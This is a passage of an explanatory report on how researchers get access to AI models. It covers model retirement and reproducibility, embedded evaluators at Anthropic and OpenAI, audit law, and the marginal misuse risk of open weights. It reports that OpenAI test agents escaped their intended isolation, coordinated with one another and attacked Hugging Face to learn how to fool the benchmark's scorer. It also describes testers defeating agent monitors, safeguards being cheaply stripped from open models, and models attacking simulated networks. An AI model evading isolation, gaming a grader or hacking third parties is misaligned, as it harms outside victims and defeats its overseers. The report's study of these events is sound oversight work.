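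Renting hardware doesn't remove the technical difficulty of working with large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say research becomes much harder above about 70 billion parameters, because researchers have to split the model across many processors and adapt their experiments to the split. Fine-tuning also needs extra memory, which researchers can reduce by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

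Academics who want to study the largest open models therefore often need remote execution too, through a service such as NDIF. They can then study only the models the host offers and run only the experiments it allows. But if one host refuses, they can look for another or rent their own machines, whereas researchers studying a closed model need its developer's permission wherever it runs.

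## Can others repeat the findings, and do they hold for closed models?

Suppose a researcher reports that a chatbot hid its mistakes from users in 30% of tests. Other people may want to rerun the tests, confirm which model gave the answers, and find out whether other models behave the same way. Downloaded weights make it fairly easy to rerun the tests and confirm the model, while an ordinary API often allows neither. But the strongest models are closed, so a finding about an open model may not apply to them.

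### When the model disappears

Johnson and Obradovich published a study that used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI later withdrew. They reported in 2024 that the study's prompts could no longer be resubmitted. Readers could still inspect the data and code but could not repeat the process that had produced the data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes this case and its own, in which models became unavailable sooner. It named fifteen models and took its measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The first model became unavailable on 16 June, and ten were unavailable by mid-August.

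Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how often papers rely on closed models that developers retire. They had an AI model extract the name of every model used in 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018, then compared the names with the retirement dates published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from these companies, 71.6% used at least one that had been deprecated, meaning its developer had announced its retirement. About a third used at least one that had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from the three companies had shut down.

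These shares have probably risen since. OpenAI shut off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in its API on 23 October, as Batista reported in *Fim de uma era* (2026). GPT-4 was the closed model used in the most papers. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so readers often could not have been sure they were using the same version even while it was available.

In medicine, some models are retired before the research that used them is published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 172 papers whose abstracts named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 of which came out after Anthropic had retired it. Their own study has the same problem, since they extracted the model names with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI will remove from its API in January 2027. They used it through Microsoft's cloud, which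 may keep it longer. Dong and colleagues used Gemma, an open-weight model, so others can rerun that step for as long as they have a copy.

### What developers promise about old models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model, and acknowledges that researchers lose access "for ongoing and comparative studies". Claude Sonnet 4.5 left Anthropic's API on 30 November 2026, about fourteen months after its release.

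Retiring a closed model can also affect research on open models. Sheshadri and colleagues' altered Llama models are public, but the agent that investigated them ran on the closed Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's promise to keep that model until at least 15 October 2026 has expired, so the company can now retire it with 60 days' notice. If it does, other researchers could investigate the same models with a new agent, but they could not repeat the original investigation.

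In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires models, because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still chat with the model and that researchers can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models.

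OpenAI promises six months' notice before shutting down most models, three months for specialised versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will follow on 14 January 2027 after three months' notice, and there is no reason in OpenAI's list of retirements for the shorter period. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

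When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-serve customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. That removes one of the few ways outsiders could fine-tune a closed model.

A request for a retired Claude model returns an error, but Google sometimes redirects requests to another model. Since 1 December 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Google announced the change a month in advance, but a researcher who misses the announcement and reruns an old script could mistake the new model's answers for the old one's. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model in the double-blind pilot, is still available.

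Companies have also removed settings that make tests easier to repeat. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next token, and researchers often set it to zero so that the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects this setting, and according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, that model ignores it. Without it, researchers have to compare averages over many prompts, and these still vary by chance. If a model hides its mistakes 30% of the time, a 1,000-prompt test will usually give a result between 27% and 33%.

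### What a downloaded copy fixes

A company cannot update or retire a copy of a model that a researcher has already downloaded. But the developer may change or remove the public version, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers keep a copy and record where and when they downloaded it. Researchers should also record their hardware, software and any compression of the weights, all of which can affect the model's answers. But Dong and colleagues found that 19% of mentions of open-weight models did not even give the number of parameters.

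With a downloaded copy, researchers can also test the model without the product around it. A commercial chatbot may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, search the web, or filter the answer. If a company tightens its filter between two tests, the chatbot will refuse more often even though its weights are the same. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably separate these effects in a closed system.

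They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that tries to measure, compare or explain models, but they make an exception for existence proofs. If a tester gets working instructions for a weapon from a closed model, this proves that the model could produce them, even after the model is gone. But to check a claim that the model does so in 2% of attempts, other researchers need access to a stable version of it.

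*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that researchers cannot repeat a model's training from open weights alone, because they also need the training data and code. With only the weights, a researcher can confirm that a model flatters its users, but cannot remove certain documents from the training data and retrain the model to see whether they caused the flattery. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are exceptions, since their developers also published the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. Some projects also repeat the training with different random starting points, so researchers can see whether a behaviour appears every time or only by chance.

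### Showing that two tests used the same weights

An ordinary API reports a model's name but doesn't prove that this model produced the answer. The risk of getting a different model is greater when researchers buy access through a reseller. Dong and colleagues cite research showing that services claiming to offer a leading model may run a different one. They also found that no major conference asks authors in its checklist which service they used.

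Remote execution in an enclave can prove which weights were tested. Besides measuring the enclave's software, the developer and evaluator can have the approved program compute a hash of the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed result. Two results with the same hash came from the same weights, even if different evaluators ran the tests a year apart. A developer could publish the hash without giving away the weights, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

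To trust this proof, outsiders need to know what the program does, because it could report the hash of one model and run another. In the Gemini pilot, they could establish this only in part, because they could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source, and AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model. Trask and colleagues report that Google publishes the expected hashes and that outsiders have validated its build process. Matching hashes in a later test would show that the same software had run both times, but outsiders would still rely partly on Google's word for what that software did.

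The paper on the pilot does not mention a hash of Gemini's weights. Adding one would be a small change, most useful together with a promise to preserve old models. Anthropic could load a retired model into an enclave years later, and an evaluator could check its hash against the one from the original test. None of the three companies' retirement policies offers this.

### Do explanations of open models apply to closed ones?

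Researchers who cannot look inside a closed model often study an open one and hope the two work the same way. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and their colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another. They ran five Llama and Qwen models themselves and used six others through APIs: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models.

Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage of text. For each, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no", measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A model that gives "yes" an 80% chance and "no" a 20% chance scores the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4, and one that finds both equally likely scores 0.

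They then removed one sentence at a time and asked again. If removing a sentence lowers the score from 1.4 to 0, that sentence contributed 1.4 to the score. Two models may both answer "yes" with a score of 1.4, but one may rely on the first sentence and the other on the last. An explanation of one model's answer would be wrong for the other.

To compare two models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line relationship with the other's scores explains. It ranges from 0, for no straight-line relationship, to 1, for an exact one.

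| What Chlenski and colleagues compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| How strongly two models favour an answer | 0.72 |
| How much each sentence contributes | 0.45 |
| How much each word contributes | 0.17 |
| Which parts of the text two models attend to (open models only) | 0.90 |
| One model's attention and another's sentence contributions | 0.002 |

The models agreed much more on the answers than on how much each sentence contributed to them. Between the five models the researchers ran themselves and the six they used through APIs, the median r² for sentence contributions was 0.40, and the worst pair scored only 0.03. For comparison, shuffling the contributions gave an r² of 0.175, and the best possible score, allowing for random variation, was at least 0.91.

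Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it processes a text. The open models attended to much the same parts of the passage, but one model's attention was almost useless for predicting which sentences affected another model's answer. This is a caution for researchers who look inside open models, because models with similar attention may not reason alike.

The gap between answers and reasons is partly an effect of the measurement method. Models that usually answer correctly will agree on which questions to answer "yes", even if their confidence varies in different ways. When the correct answer was "yes", r² was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentences; when it was "no", r² was 0.41 for answers and 0.43 for sentences. The modest agreement about sentences is therefore firmer evidence than the contrast with answers.

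An open model can still be a good guide to a closed one in some cases. On the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B picked out the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing by word overlap would have been right 63% of the time, and guessing 29%. On the other questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answers did not help identify the questions on which it was a good guide.

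The study tested reading comprehension, which is very different from deception or refusal. It examined which parts of a text matter, not how the models process them internally. It left out the Claude and GPT-5 models because their APIs do not return probabilities. In January, OpenAI will shut down two of the three closed models the study included, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Some safety findings carry over from open models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues' review includes attack prompts that researchers built on open models and used against closed ones. Attacks are easy to check because anyone can try the prompt on the closed model and see whether it works. Researchers can't test a lie detector trained on an open model's activations on a closed model without access to its internals. There is reason to doubt it would work, because the detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse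 on new kinds of lies even within the same models.

Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a stand-in on the same kind of claim researchers want to make about the closed model. For example, a researcher who wants to know which words in a prompt trigger a refusal could remove words one at a time and compare both models' responses. Showing that both models refuse the same prompts would not be enough.

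### Repeatable results or relevant ones

Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on open models, but the results may not apply to the strongest systems. They can get relevant results by studying hosted closed models, though others may not be able to repeat that work.

Most researchers study models much smaller than the best open ones, so the dilemma is more serious than the small gap between the best open and closed models suggests. In Dong and colleagues' audit, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.1. The audit covers language research in general, so safety researchers may choose differently. However, Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both used a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is also much smaller than GLM-5.1.

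Results become hard to repeat when only one company has a model's weights and can decide to stop running it. Remote execution does not by itself cause this problem, since NDIF's users could use downloaded copies of the models if it closed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing an open model alongside the closed one while both are available. Dong and colleagues propose that papers using a hosted model publish the model's raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Other people can use saved answers to check the scoring, but not to find out how the retired model would have answered a different question.

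## Who decides which researchers get in and what they may publish?

Anyone may download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results without telling its developer. A licence may limit what people do with the model, but the developer does not approve each study. Researchers who want to look inside a closed model need its developer's consent, usually at several stages. The developer decides who gets access, what they may examine and for how long, which code they may run, and often which parts of the report the public may read.

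### How each approval can bias the results

Decisions about access and publication can distort what the public learns even when everyone is honest. A developer that chooses its own evaluators may prefer people whose methods it knows, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

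Limits on scope determine which faults an evaluator can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, so they could not see what went wrong while the company was training the model or using it internally. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from wider access, but the breach of Hugging Face described below did begin during a company's own tests.

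Code review lets the developer see the test in advance, and it can also favour established methods over new ones. Reviewers may quickly approve a familiar benchmark but refuse an experiment whose purpose they don't understand.

A developer that controls publication can mislead readers without editing any report. Suppose ten teams test a model and five find a serious fault. If the developer lets the five favourable reports appear immediately but delays three of the others, two of the seven available reports (29%) will describe a serious fault, even though half the teams found one.

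Developers have good reasons for wanting some of this control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues add that access can expose personal information. A report on how to get past a model's refusals could also help people misuse the model until the company fixes the flaw, which is a reason to delay publication.

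Vetting researchers carefully is not enough to protect the weights if each researcher receives a copy. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Remote execution would have removed that risk, because the researchers would have had no copy to leak.

Other reasons for secrecy are harder to defend. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may worry about outsiders uncovering improprieties that could damage their reputation or expose them to legal action. A company can use the same right of redaction to remove a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one, and readers of the report can't tell which it removed.

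### What researchers need, and the idea of a safe harbour

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager of the Oxford AI Governance Initiative investigated what access researchers need. Their classification, as Hurel and colleagues describe it, separates sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Each has different security implications. Bucknall and Trager also found "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful to researchers if a company offered them as a service. The auditing experiments of 2025 and 2026 have since provided part of the answer, but developers still have no agreed list of these functions, so they decide case by case.

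Companies' terms of use often forbid uninvited researchers from trying to get around a model's safeguards, although safety testers need to do this. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing in good faith.

The idea has made limited progress. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* was still recommending safe harbours to policymakers and developers, limited to auditors who follow established best practices. Hurel and colleagues list them among the terms that developers and evaluators could write into a contract. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has something close to a safe harbour: companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators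 follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data.

A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment for using the access they have, but does not give them more access. A researcher with an ordinary account could test a chatbot's refusals with less fear of losing the account, but still could not read the model's activations.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have recently begun inviting evaluators to work inside their offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this embedded assessment, and define it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The first took place in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic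 had not known about.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees continuing access of this kind. They have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

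The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

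METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which partly disagrees with the company. The review agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

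The terms therefore left METR free to criticise Anthropic, which a veto might have prevented. But they let Anthropic withhold much of the evidence that readers would need to judge who was right. This power is broader than the word "narrow" suggests, even if Anthropic used it only to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

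Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

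OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. The assessors had just started at the time, so the fairest test will be whether OpenAI widens their scope when they ask for more.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

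An inquiry at OpenAI a few months earlier shows in more detail what such terms allow. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they have to break into software through a known flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

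OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and answered seven agreed questions. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to fix the problem.

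Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. METR says that OpenAI's dates began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how the company had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. When a second draft pointed out that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set and allowed another two days. Evaluators who can return with follow-up questions can therefore correct some of the bias in what a company first chooses to show them.

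The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all of this themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators also could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. Publishing the model's weights would have let anyone try this test, but would not have given them OpenAI's records of the attack.

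OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

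METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It admits in a footnote that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but the admission is the best direct evidence that control over access can influence a report's contents.

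| Arrangement | Outsiders | Time | What the company may do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six | Continuing | Redact, but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not stated | Six weeks | Redact confidential information and request delays |
| Inquiry into the breach | Three | Six days | Redact any non-public information except the general terms |

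### Embedded assessors or enclaves

An embedded assessor can study a company's procedures and live systems, which an enclave doesn't contain. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model, such as whether a company monitors all its agents and what it does when one behaves suspiciously. METR's tester found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the live system. An evaluator with access only to the model in an enclave could have measured how often it tried to evade a monitor, but not whether Anthropic's monitors would have caught it.

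However, embedded assessors do not necessarily get more access to the model. The investigators at OpenAI read thousands of pages of records but could not ask the main model any questions, whereas AVERI could ask Gemini its own secret questions without entering Google's offices.

Few researchers are likely to be admitted if they have to work on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people working inside a company will come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Each measure makes it more expensive to admit another person. An enclave could serve many more researchers because each leaves with only the approved results. So far, though, the Gemini pilot has admitted only two organisations.

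Goyal and colleagues describe this as a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many auditors who are more independent but have less access. Their auditing experiments suggest that the better choice depends on the task.

The main objection to embedded assessment is that the assessors may not be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside.

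METR's published disagreement with Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this criticism, since a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. But METR's footnote about the OpenAI inquiry supports Gyges's point about revocable access. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has to consider whether it will be invited back, even if it charges nothing.

Enclaves solve only part of this problem. They protect a test from the developer once it has started, but the developer can refuse the next test as easily as it can revoke an embedded evaluator's access. An embedded evaluator working on company equipment lacks that protection during a test, and the supervision that guards trade secrets could also reveal what the evaluator suspects.

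Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access, EconoTimes reported. A second evaluator could rerun a test in an enclave if the developer kept the model, but no other outsider can repeat METR's judgement of confidential documents at Anthropic.

The two approaches would work better together. An embedded assessor could check, on the company's own systems, that customers get the same model the enclave tested, and leave the secret test questions to outside evaluators.

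### What the law requires

Laws could reduce evaluators' dependence on goodwill, but the main texts do little to open a model's internals to outsiders.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories also commit to giving these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate.

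The Code does not define "sufficient", and the companies choose the evaluators. It also commits signatories to giving some outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, but signatories may provide this through an API, on company premises, or by publishing the weights. An academic turned away by a company could not use the Code to demand a model's activations.

Illinois' SB 315 requires a different kind of outside scrutiny. Under one provision quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Under another, they must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The developer again chooses the auditor, and neither provision mentions access to weights or activations. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed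 its published procedures without running an experiment on the model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state, but not to admit outside auditors. The reporting duty is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face did not trigger it, because the law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents carried out the breach during an evaluation. The only public account of the attack by outsiders therefore exists because OpenAI chose to invite one.

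The FRONTIER Act is still a federal proposal, so it does not require developers to give anyone access. Goyal and colleagues mention that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. For now, the United States relies on promises such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

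Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose stronger terms that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body and, eventually, to a government agency. Anthropic's arrangement already includes the statement about redactions, but METR's November report suggests that it still lacks a narrow definition of what the company may redact.

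### Attempts at common standards

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop methods for remote evaluation using OpenMined's software, including PySyft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. The two organisations want to make rigorous tests possible when the parties cannot share a model, its data or the test questions. The results will feed into voluntary standards. Even a voluntary standard could help evaluators, because a developer would find it harder to refuse a test on the grounds that no safe method exists.

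Hurel and colleagues' report for RUSI tries to standardise the decision about access itself. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and drew up a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating that its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix looks like this:

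| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Read training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and that sending queries is among the least risky kinds of access. This counts against letting researchers fine-tune closed models, even though fine-tuning is one of the most effective ways to uncover hidden abilities. But much of the danger comes from changes that persist and affect other users. A host could avoid this by letting researchers fine-tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards, and Hurel and colleagues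 recommend isolated fine-tuning.

The matrix is also too coarse to rate remote execution. It puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, and the high rating for theft reflects the danger of someone copying the weights directly. A well-designed host would let researchers read activations while preventing anyone from copying the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves to protect against theft, but do not rate how much risk would remain with one in place.

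They expect others to revise the matrix. The most useful addition might be what evaluators would miss without each kind of access, because a developer that consults only a list of risks will find it easier to refuse a request than to grant one.

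## How much misuse does open release add?

The marginal risk of an open-weight release is the harm people could do with the model beyond what hosted models and other tools already let them do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 attempts to break into companies succeed today, and 53 would succeed after the release of a new open model. Even if attackers used the model in 30 of those 53 break-ins, its marginal risk would be only the three that would otherwise have failed.

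### The argument in four premises

The case against releasing a model's weights has four premises:

1. The model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.
2. People who download it can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can watch what they do with their copies, or stop them.
4. They cannot already get an equally useful tool elsewhere.

If the first or last premise is false, the release adds little risk. A model that contains no dangerous knowledge is harmless even without safeguards, and a dangerous model adds little risk if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. The third premise is the least disputed, because a developer cannot see or recall private copies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that commercial services that run open models for customers could do some monitoring, but an attacker can avoid those services.

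Kapoor and colleagues also proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk.

| Step | Question |
|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm can people do without open models? |
| Existing defences | What already prevents or limits it? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much does the open model add? |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt to what it adds? |
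| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the estimate wrong? |

The first step is to specify the danger in the first premise, and the next three are to test whether the model adds to that danger. The four premises don't cover the fifth step, which is to assess whether defenders can adapt quickly and so limit the harm from a new threat.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They judged this risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because people already had tools for that. Models have since become much better at hacking, so that judgement needs testing again.

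### How easily people remove safeguards

In the toy model that refuses the bomb question, one small change to three weights removed the refusal. Real models have proved nearly as easy to change. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still described refusal training as often easily reversible, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

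Most attackers would not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that one person can alter a model and pass the result on to many others. The number of people able to remove safeguards therefore matters less than whether anyone does it and shares the copy. Developers are trying to build models that resist such changes, but for now the safeguards on the leading open models can be removed.

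Tests of an unaltered open model can therefore understate what attackers could do with it. OpenAI tried to correct for this in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared them with other models. The copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could already do with other open models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model.

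This was a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because it measured the version an attacker would want. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison with o3 covers only part of the marginal risk. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's services, where the company could filter requests and close accounts, so a slightly weaker open model could still be more useful to an attacker.

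### Cyberattacks

The threat depends a good deal on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test a model. A model that writes working attack code could give a beginner a new ability. An experienced criminal group already has that ability, so the model would mostly save it time and allow more attacks.

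The existing risk of cyberattacks is high. Criminals were breaking into companies long before language models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers working without the best AI models can find many of the same flaws those models find. Existing defences, such as software updates, network monitoring and backups, are uneven. A small hospital, for example, may run software with flaws that the software's maker fixed years ago.

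The best evidence on what open models add to misuse comes from government testers. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model gets a flawed version and the official fix, and builds the most powerful attack it can. Testers award points for each stage of the attack that works. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, against 38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Across all its cyber tests, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with Claude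 Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The closed models scored this well with their external filters turned off. An attacker using the public services would have faced those filters, and so would have had to choose between a stronger model that might refuse and a weaker one that mostly did not. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to have responded more to a request's wording than to what the work could be used for.

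Less than a week after that assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3, a larger Chinese model whose weights were due for release a few days later. They used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
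| Whole attacks completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed its attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that an open model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The network had no staff or software defending it, so an attacker could expect worse results against a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of the ten attempts.

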